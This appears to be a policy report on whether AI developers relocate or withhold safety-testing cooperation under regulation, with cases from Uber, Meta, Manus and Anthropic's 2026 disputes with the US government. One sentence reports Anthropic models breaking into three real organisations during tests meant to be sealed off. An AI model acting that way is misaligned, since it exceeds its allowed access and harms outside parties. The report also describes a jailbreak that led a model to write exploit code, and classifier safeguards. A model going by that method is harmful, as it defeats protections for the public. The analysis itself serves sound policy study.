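In May 2017 Texas passed a law that took the power to regulate ride-hailing away from its cities and required background checks but not fingerprinting. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the day the governor signed it. Their absence had given legislators an example of local rules driving companies out. But about forty other states had already adopted statewide ride-hailing rules, mostly without companies leaving first, so lobbying alone might have been enough in Texas too.

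### Meta blocks news in Canada

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, requires the largest online platforms to pay news organisations for carrying their work. Meta said it would instead remove news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and began doing so on August 1. Lancieri and colleagues list Canada, Spain and Australia among the places where Google or Meta has withdrawn services rather than comply with local rules.

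Meta stayed in Canada and still sells advertising there. It removed news from its platforms, and because the law covers only platforms that carry news, this also ended its duty to pay. The government had estimated that Meta would owe about C$62 million a year. Meta said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and early traffic data showed little change in how much Canadians used the site.

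News organisations lost far more. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that after a year their engagement on Facebook and Instagram had fallen by 85% and nearly a third of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. Politicians also criticised Meta during the wildfires of August 2023, when people fleeing their homes couldn't share news reports on Facebook, but the company kept the block.

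Meta had reason to think blocking news in Canada would work. In February 2021 it removed news in Australia over a similar law, and restored it about a week later after the government agreed to amend that law. Meta also had more at stake than C$62 million, since other countries might have copied the Canadian law if Meta had paid.

This time the government didn't give Meta what it wanted, and the act was still in force in 2025. The government did compromise with Google, which had threatened to remove news from its search engine. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year into a single fund, well below the government's estimate of C$172 million. Google got this concession even though it had more to lose than Meta by carrying out its threat, since news matters more to a search engine than to a social network.

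### Manus moves from China to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human help. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025, and within weeks the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. The investment valued the company at nearly $500 million, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The United States restricts American investment in Chinese AI, and the Treasury Department began asking questions. Manus moved to Singapore almost immediately afterwards, Semafor reports.

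Manus therefore left China largely to escape an American rule. It also wanted to use American AI models such as Anthropic's Claude, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the company denied moving to get advanced chips and said it didn't need them because it doesn't develop large language models.

Manus had little to move because it had no chips or models of its own. It replaced its Beijing structure with a Cayman Islands holding company and a Singapore operating company. According to UTS, the company had 120 employees and relocated 40 core engineers. TMTPost's *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* reported layoffs among those left behind, and the company stopped serving customers in China.

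Manus's move to Singapore seemed to have worked for a while. On December 29, 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company, for about $2 billion according to press reports. In March 2026 an analyst told Fortune (2026) that moving to Singapore helps only companies that cut all operational ties to China, and that Manus had closed almost all its operations in China.

### China undoes the sale

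On April 27, 2026, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued a single-line order prohibiting Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and telling the companies to undo it (Crellin 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). On its face, the deal took place outside China, between an American buyer and a Singapore company, according to a legal analysis from Chambers. Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the order was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under security rules that date from 2021.

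China still had power over the people involved after Manus had left. It temporarily barred Xiao Hong, the founder, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, from leaving the country. Meta also had reason to obey China's block on the deal, because about a tenth of its revenue came from customers in China. Singapore didn't object. One of its ministers said that a technology company's home government decides whether it may relocate, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

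By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, as Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. Earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, later paid Meta $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Manus became independent again on September 1.

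Manus lost its American owner but did well financially. In October it raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. China lifted the travel bans, and the company advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing. A person close to the deal said that regulators had got what they wanted and that Chinese investors now dominated the ownership, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reports that in December the company still had an office in Singapore, with just over 100 staff, and was developing a product for China.

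China has since made such moves harder. On October 16 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the controls would restrict core technology for models trained on sensitive Chinese data if the models have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the list was still a draft on November 20, but companies already had to register exports of anything on it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that registration is also required when control of Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner, so another sale like that of Manus would probably have to be registered.

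China's new controls may push founders to leave earlier. Some Chinese entrepreneurs now give up Chinese subsidies to start their companies in Singapore, with little more than an idea. The bosses of one small Singapore firm, whose engineers are mostly contractors in Chengdu, think it would be worth 10 to 15 times more in America than in China. Other founders say they won't return to China because of reports that it has extended its travel restrictions to the relatives of AI researchers, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*.

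### What carries over to frontier AI

| Case | What could move | What the companies lost | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption controls | Programming by foreign teams | Foreign sales | The government lifted most of it in 2000 |
| Uber and Lyft in Austin | Nothing | A year of business in one city | Texas overrode it |
| Meta in Canada | Nothing | Apparently little | It stayed, with a compromise for Google |
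| Manus | Its legal seat and about 40 engineers | Its Chinese business, then the sale to Meta | China proposed stricter controls |

RSA and Manus needed little equipment, so they could work abroad with a few dozen people or fewer. A frontier developer has enormous data centers, which makes it more like the energy-intensive industries in the pollution studies. Those studies suggest that a strict rule would affect where a developer builds its next data center long before it caused the developer to move an existing one.

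The studies of environmental rules are a worse guide to how much a strict AI rule might cost. Most environmental rules raise a factory's expenses modestly, whereas a rule that can stop a release could cost an AI developer most of the value of a model that took a year to build. Companies might do much more to avoid that loss than a typical factory owner would do to avoid buying a filter.

Controls on American products achieve less if customers can get something equally good elsewhere. This was the best argument in the encryption dispute, and it also applies to AI. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers closed much of the gap with American ones in the summer of 2026. But customers only needed encryption that was good enough, and dozens of countries could supply it. Very few companies can train a leading AI model, so a rule that delays the most dangerous one could still be useful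 for as long as foreign models are weaker.

Austin's experience applies more to American states than to countries. Uber and Lyft got Texas to override Austin's rules, much as AI companies want Congress to override state laws, but no higher legislature can override a federal or EU law. Austin was also a tiny part of Uber's business, while California and the EU each account for a larger share of a frontier developer's.

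The Canadian case most resembles Meta's decision to withhold its free Llama models from Europe, since both cost Meta little. The Canadian case is a poor guide to how developers that depend on subscription revenue would act.

The Manus case shows that a government can act against a company after it has moved, but Washington couldn't copy everything that Beijing did. American courts probably wouldn't let the government stop engineers from travelling merely because they worked on AI. The president's powers over exports and foreign deals are strong against an established company but would do much less to stop an engineer who leaves to found one abroad.

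## Do companies withhold safety cooperation when governments regulate?

There is no public record of an AI company withdrawing from government safety testing in protest at regulation. Meta came closest in 2025, when it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but it was declining a new commitment rather than withdrawing from an existing one. In September 2026 Anthropic kept a model from British testers, apparently because the White House had asked it to. Testing by US and UK government bodies has grown since 2024, a period in which several governments passed AI laws.

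The record has large gaps, though, because most testing is voluntary and confidential. A company could give testers fewer days or staff hours without anyone outside noticing.

### What the testers receive

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The memoranda would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

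The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either side can stop cooperating without penalty. Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian think tank, complained to GZERO Media (2024) that outsiders didn't know how much access the government would get or whether it could ask a company to delay a release.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past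 its refusals. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access. It tested 16 models in its first year without any statutory powers (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). The government had promised legislation to put the institute on a legal footing, but two years later its access still depended on voluntary agreements.

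Governments can also neglect the arrangement. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In April 2026 the government hired a director and pushed him out within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. With so little money, CAISI might test fewer models even if every company cooperated fully.

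### What the law now compels

The EU has gone furthest in making cooperation mandatory. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model on the EU market if it can't tell from the developer's documents whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to test the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

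| Kind of help | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Expected of those who sign the Code; others must show in another way that they manage serious risks | Compulsory for large developers | Compulsory for large developers |
| Reports of serious incidents | Compulsory, without undue delay | Compulsory, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Compulsory, within 72 hours |
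| Access for government testers after release | Compulsory if the Commission demands it | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government testing before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

SB 53 also requires large developers to state, when they release a model, how far outside evaluators were involved, though it does not require them to use outside evaluators.

American federal policy is harder to classify. President Trump's AI task force said on October 9, 2026 that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but testing remained formally voluntary.

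Testers probably learn most from examining a model before release with its safeguards off, and no law in the table makes companies allow this.

### Why regulation might make companies less helpful

A test can produce evidence against the company that agreed to it. Suppose a government tester finds that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The developer adds a filter, decides it is good enough and releases the model. If somebody later gets past the filter, a regulator or a victim's lawyer will want the tester's report, because it shows that the developer knew about the danger. Without the test, the developer could have said that it didn't know. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.2 billion.

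Companies are more likely to withhold safety cooperation if testers share their findings with officials who can punish the company. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that a weakness Amazon had flagged in Anthropic's safeguards eventually led to export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Amazon isn't a government tester, but another developer could reasonably decide to be careful about who sees its flaws.

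This argument has limits. A developer that refuses a test also looks bad in court, since the refusal suggests it preferred not to know. It may want to find any flaws before criminals do, particularly when the tester has classified knowledge about weapons that the company can't get elsewhere.

A company could also bargain with voluntary access by telling a government that it will keep providing early access only if lawmakers drop a bill's strictest clause. Carrying out the threat would save the company some staff time and keep some evidence from officials, but the company would lose free expert testing and a good deal of goodwill.

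In the United States, losing the federal government's goodwill could seriously harm a company, because the government can respond with export controls. A threat to stop helping a foreign tester is easier to believe, because the American government has less reason to object and the company may have fewer customers to lose.

### Why regulation might make them more helpful

Compulsory testing removes the advantage of skipping tests. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models. Testing costs each of them $20 million in staff time and delay, and a developer that skips it takes $50 million in sales from a rival that tests (these figures are invented).

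If the rival tests, a company loses $20 million by testing too and gains $50 million by skipping. If the rival skips, the company loses $70 million by testing and nothing by skipping. Either way, it does $70 million better by skipping. If the law makes both companies test, each loses only the $20 million, and neither takes sales from the other. Both might gain overall if testing prevented a scandal that would have hurt them both.

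In practice the largest developers do volunteer, so volunteering must cost them less than in this example, or benefit them more. Testers can often work during the time a company already needs to prepare its release.

Companies may also cooperate because they expect regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic's agreements with the US institute became public on August 29, 2024, a day after California's legislature passed SB 1047. Brian Albrecht, an economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, told GZERO Media that sharing models was "a very standard response to expected regulation". OpenAI was opposing the Californian bill at the time, and Altman welcomed the agreement and wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level". The companies and the institute must have begun negotiating well before August 28, but a working federal programme gave OpenAI another argument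 against a state one.

The pressure was more direct by the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both negotiated with federal agencies before widely releasing their latest models. Axios describes the process as formally voluntary, but says it had involved threats of export controls and disagreements between agencies. Altman called it "very productive". He may have meant it, but he was unlikely to complain on television because he needs the same officials' goodwill for his next model.

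The drawback of compelling cooperation is that a company may do only what the law requires. A law can order a developer to provide a model, but it is harder to order the developer's engineers to explain the model's odd behaviour over the phone or suggest a test that officials hadn't thought of.

### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

American aviation has dealt with a similar problem for about fifty years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake there. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

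The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of near misses. But the FAA also punishes pilots, so they had good reason not to confess to it. The next year, the space agency NASA, which had no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports.

A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude by mistake has ten days to send NASA a report. NASA removes identifying details, adds the report to a public database and sends the pilot a dated receipt. The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot, but it can still discover the error from radar records and find that the pilot broke a rule. If it does, the pilot can avoid a fine or suspension by showing the receipt.

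This immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and pilots can't use it if the FAA has found them in violation within the past five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

In an AI version, a developer might discover that a released model can help people break into power stations, and report it within ten days to a body that can't fine anyone. A regulator could still investigate using other evidence, but it would waive the fine if the developer fixed the flaw promptly and hadn't known about it at release. The developer would get no protection if it had hidden the flaw or if someone had already used it to cause serious harm.

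Anonymity would be difficult to copy, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and a description of the model would often identify its maker. The FAA's separate programme for airlines is a better match because it doesn't require anonymity. An airline can avoid a fine if it discloses its own violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and agrees on a lasting fix.

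The aviation programmes also operate alongside very strict regulation. Airlines can't fly without a certificate, and investigators examine every crash. The aviation example therefore supports protecting honest reports but offers little support for replacing binding rules with voluntary ones.

Existing AI laws offer much less protection. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but not from the attorney general. In the EU, a company that tests an AI system in an official "regulatory sandbox" can't be fined for breaking the AI Act if it follows the agreed plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith. This is closer to aviation's immunity, but it doesn't cover a developer that privately gives UK AISI a new model.

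Like NASA, UK AISI has no power to punish developers. Its role is to build evidence and inform government decisions, according to a ministerial answer published by Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI, by contrast, is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Officials have since asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office as well, two former officials told the Associated Press. A developer may worry that what it tells CAISI will reach the people who can block its models.

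### Late or missing tests before 2026

The dispute about British access began with an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to UK AISI, 11 countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that they would work together on testing new models before release, but nobody published the terms.

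In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI pre-deployment access to its models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public model, without an early test by the institute. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Nick Clegg of Meta told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

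Clegg objected to repeated testing, which is related to regulation, but Britain had no binding rule for Meta to protest against. Clark's complaint was about practicalities, and Anthropic's later behaviour supports him. Jackson reports that Clark said UK AISI tested the company's next major model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release. A company that had refused on principle would have been unlikely to agree to testing within months.

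The next accusations were against Google, which had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to report its models' capabilities and risks publicly, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had helped test them. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without this information. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking this promise (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). Google told Time that it had shared the model with UK AISI, but Time established that the institute didn't have it before release.

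Google had called the March release experimental, which may be why it didn't follow its usual steps. Competition is another plausible reason. There is no sign that Google was protesting a law, and it gave UK AISI early access to Gemini 3 later that year. In October 2026 the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

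### Who signed the EU's Code

Companies had a clear chance to protest when the EU finished its Code of Practice in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three, though Google said it still worried that the rules would slow AI in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went far beyond the AI Act. The refusal was a protest against regulation, and Meta gave its reason publicly, which companies rarely do when they withhold cooperation.

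Meta's refusal to sign the voluntary Code is hard to describe as a withdrawal of safety cooperation, however. The AI Act still binds Meta, and the Commission had said that developers who did not sign might get more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta may therefore face closer compulsory supervision than if it had signed.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. If xAI had wanted to punish the EU by giving less help on safety, it would hardly have signed the safety chapter and refused the other two.

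Anthropic's dispute with the American government is stronger evidence that companies keep safety cooperation separate from their disputes with governments. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court. Tom's Hardware reports that two lawsuits were still unresolved in May, when Anthropic had just renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI. The company had a grievance and a legal way to retaliate, but it kept cooperating. It may have thought that an agreement with one part of the government would help it in a fight with another.

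### Mythos in Britain and the EU

The release of Anthropic's Mythos models is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Mythos is very good at finding security flaws, so Anthropic limited it to selected organisations. UK AISI tested the first version before its limited launch in April 2026. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this version was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reported that, as of June, UK AISI was still the only body outside the United States known to have had access.

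The EU waited much longer. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos in late May, but the two sides negotiated for months over what type of access and how much. They also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

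Britain, which had no AI law, got the model before release, while the EU, which had the strictest law, got it five months later. This is what we would expect if companies withheld cooperation from governments that regulate them.

Other explanations fit at least as well. UK AISI had been testing Anthropic's models for two years, while ENISA had to negotiate terms from scratch. ENISA also doesn't enforce the AI Act's rules on models, so withholding Mythos from it probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic avoid those rules. The White House restricted foreign access to Mythos during the talks. OpenAI was subject to the same European law, yet ENISA was also testing its GPT-6 Astra by September 11, about a week after the model's release, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

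Britain then lost its advantage without passing any new law. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and gave it to neither UK AISI nor ENISA. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the British institute before launch. Henry de Zoete, who runs UK AISI, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access. In the same letter, quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), he said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

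Anthropic gave no public reason at first, and commentators offered their own explanations. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Washington was starting to treat its lead in AI as a security asset. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's rules on online speech. Only his explanation, among those TNW quoted, involved British regulation, and he offered no evidence that Anthropic shared his view.

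A much likelier explanation than a quarrel with Britain emerged later that month. The White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The date of the request isn't known, so it could have come after Anthropic's own decision.

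According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the administration dropped the request in October, reportedly after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan then confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, though he named only Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

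Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded from this that governments should make independent testing mandatory. That would help when a developer is unwilling, but it wouldn't have helped much here, because a British law would have little power over a model that Anthropic offered only to American organisations. If the US government turned its request into an export ban, Anthropic would have to break American law to obey a British testing law.

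### Anthropic's pause for security reasons

In July 2026, weeks after the export order, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models. The timing alone might suggest that the company was retaliating against the government.

Anthropic gave security as its reason for the halt. It had discovered that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that were supposed to be closed off from the internet. It described the halt in a post on August 31, along with a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. A company trying to pressure a government would have had no reason to pause its own training.

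The halt would still appear as a drop in cooperation in any simple count of tests. Anyone using that count to judge a law's effect would need to know why each test didn't happen. Besides the law, possible reasons include a staff shortage at the tester, the developer's view that a model wasn't new enough to need a test, and a government request like the one about Mythos 5.1.

### What the silence can and cannot show

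Governments keep much of the relevant information private. In January 2026, a member of the British Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI early access to their latest models. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the government doesn't give a running commentary on the models it tests. His reply didn't reveal whether any of the four companies had cooperated.

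The US government has become less open over time. CAISI stopped publishing its research, and by August Congress was asking why. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models that month but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them.

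The absence of reports is stronger evidence against some kinds of withholding than others. When a company refuses to give testers a model at all, this usually becomes public. The press reported the Mythos 5.1 case within two weeks, although it took about five months to establish what had happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a company gave testers four days instead of ten, outsiders might never find out.

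The lack of reports is decent evidence against open refusals to cooperate, but almost no evidence about quieter reductions. Suppose there was a 20% chance that some company had reduced its cooperation because of a new law (the figures are again invented). If the company had refused to hand over a model, and this had perhaps a 70% chance of being reported, the lack of a report lowers the probability to 7%. If the company had only cut the testers' time, and this had a 10% chance of being reported, the probability falls only to 18%.

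The testing bodies could fill most of this gap with little effort. After each major release, they could publish whether they had received the model beforehand, how many days they had with it and whether the developer had removed its safeguards. This would not reveal any dangerous findings. It would also make it harder for a company to carry out a threat to reduce cooperation unnoticed, which may give some companies a reason to oppose it.

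## How did Anthropic respond to binding US government action in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic fought one US government action in court and obeyed another while negotiating to end it. In March the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from defense work because the company insisted on two limits on the military use of its models. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched both off worldwide. Anthropic never publicly threatened to leave the United States, and ended the June dispute by promising the government more help with safety testing.

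### A dispute over military use

The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for two exceptions, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, after the company refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required the armed forces to stop using its models and barred defense contractors from using them in government work.

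In this dispute, the government was a customer that wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on its product, whereas a safety regulator usually wants a company to add them. Anthropic's refusal is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to a strict safety law. It does show that the company will risk revenue to keep a public position, which could make any future threat from it easier to believe.

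The exclusion was never complete. The National Security Agency (NSA) kept working with Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on April 17. The administration also wanted more federal agencies to test their own networks with Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic was able to fight one department partly because other parts of the government still wanted its product.

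### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate lawsuit. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation of the company as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" and that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them.

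On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter its Claude models to refuse national security work. It had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said the law was concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law was written for.

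The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but the ruling doesn't bar the company from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The California judge's permanent injunction also stands, but contractors must still follow the designation the D.C. Circuit upheld, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

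National Law Review points out that the appeals court's reasoning could apply to any American supplier whose restrictions obstruct the government's aims. A developer that trains its models to refuse certain requests for safety reasons might lose defense work on the same grounds. After six months of litigation, Anthropic had won a ruling that the government had retaliated against it, but it had not regained its defense business.

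### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, passes many questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model instead of answering them. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said that it was complying but disagreed with the decision,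 and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

The concern was a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the results are correct, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something they could do with a model already on sale.

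Anthropic could apparently have avoided the order by taking Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Officials asked it to do so and Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The company then obeyed the order within hours. A government that relies on voluntary requests to stop a release should probably expect some to fail, even with a company that says it takes safety seriously.

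Anthropic objected mainly to the standard for recalling a model. No developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases if the standard applied to every developer. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon can hardly complain when the government believes it. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The pressure on OpenAI later that month suggests that at least some of the caution was genuine, although OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received an order after its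 launch.

### How the models came back

Negotiations began at once. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei, who had poor relations with the administration, stayed in the background, and that people familiar with the talks said this reduced friction. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

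On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned before Fable 5. This order makes sense if officials mainly cared about who was using a model, because they could approve a short list of organisations but could not individually approve Fable 5's millions of users.

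To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic changed the model's safeguards. Fable 5 relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got only slightly past them. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but Fable 5 now also refuses ordinary programming work more often.

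CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's summary, not a published finding. If accurate, it is awkward for the government, because its own testers thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly justified the order.

Anthropic also made four promises about future models.

| Promise | What the government would get |
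|---|---|
| Early access | Important new models and their safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff to help test them |
| Warnings | Quick notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse, and threat reports before publication |
| Joint research | Dedicated teams at Anthropic and a "significant" amount of computing power |
| A common standard | Help in developing a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers |

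Anthropic gave no figures for the staff or computing power, and its post set no penalty for breaking its promises. The early access partly continued work it had done with the government for nearly two years. Still, Anthropic offered more staff time and computing power, the things a resentful company could most easily hold back.

Anthropic also began drafting a scoring system for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak would score higher if it let users do more than existing tools allow, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, or was easy to find. The scores would help developers decide what to fix first. They would also help developers resist another order like the one in June, since Anthropic could argue that Amazon's technique would have scored too low to justify a recall.

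The government lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Wingrove and Metz call the order the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations up to then.

Closer cooperation with Washington may have reduced Anthropic's cooperation with UK AISI, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release but didn't get Mythos 5.1 in September.

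### Voluntary vetting, with export controls behind it

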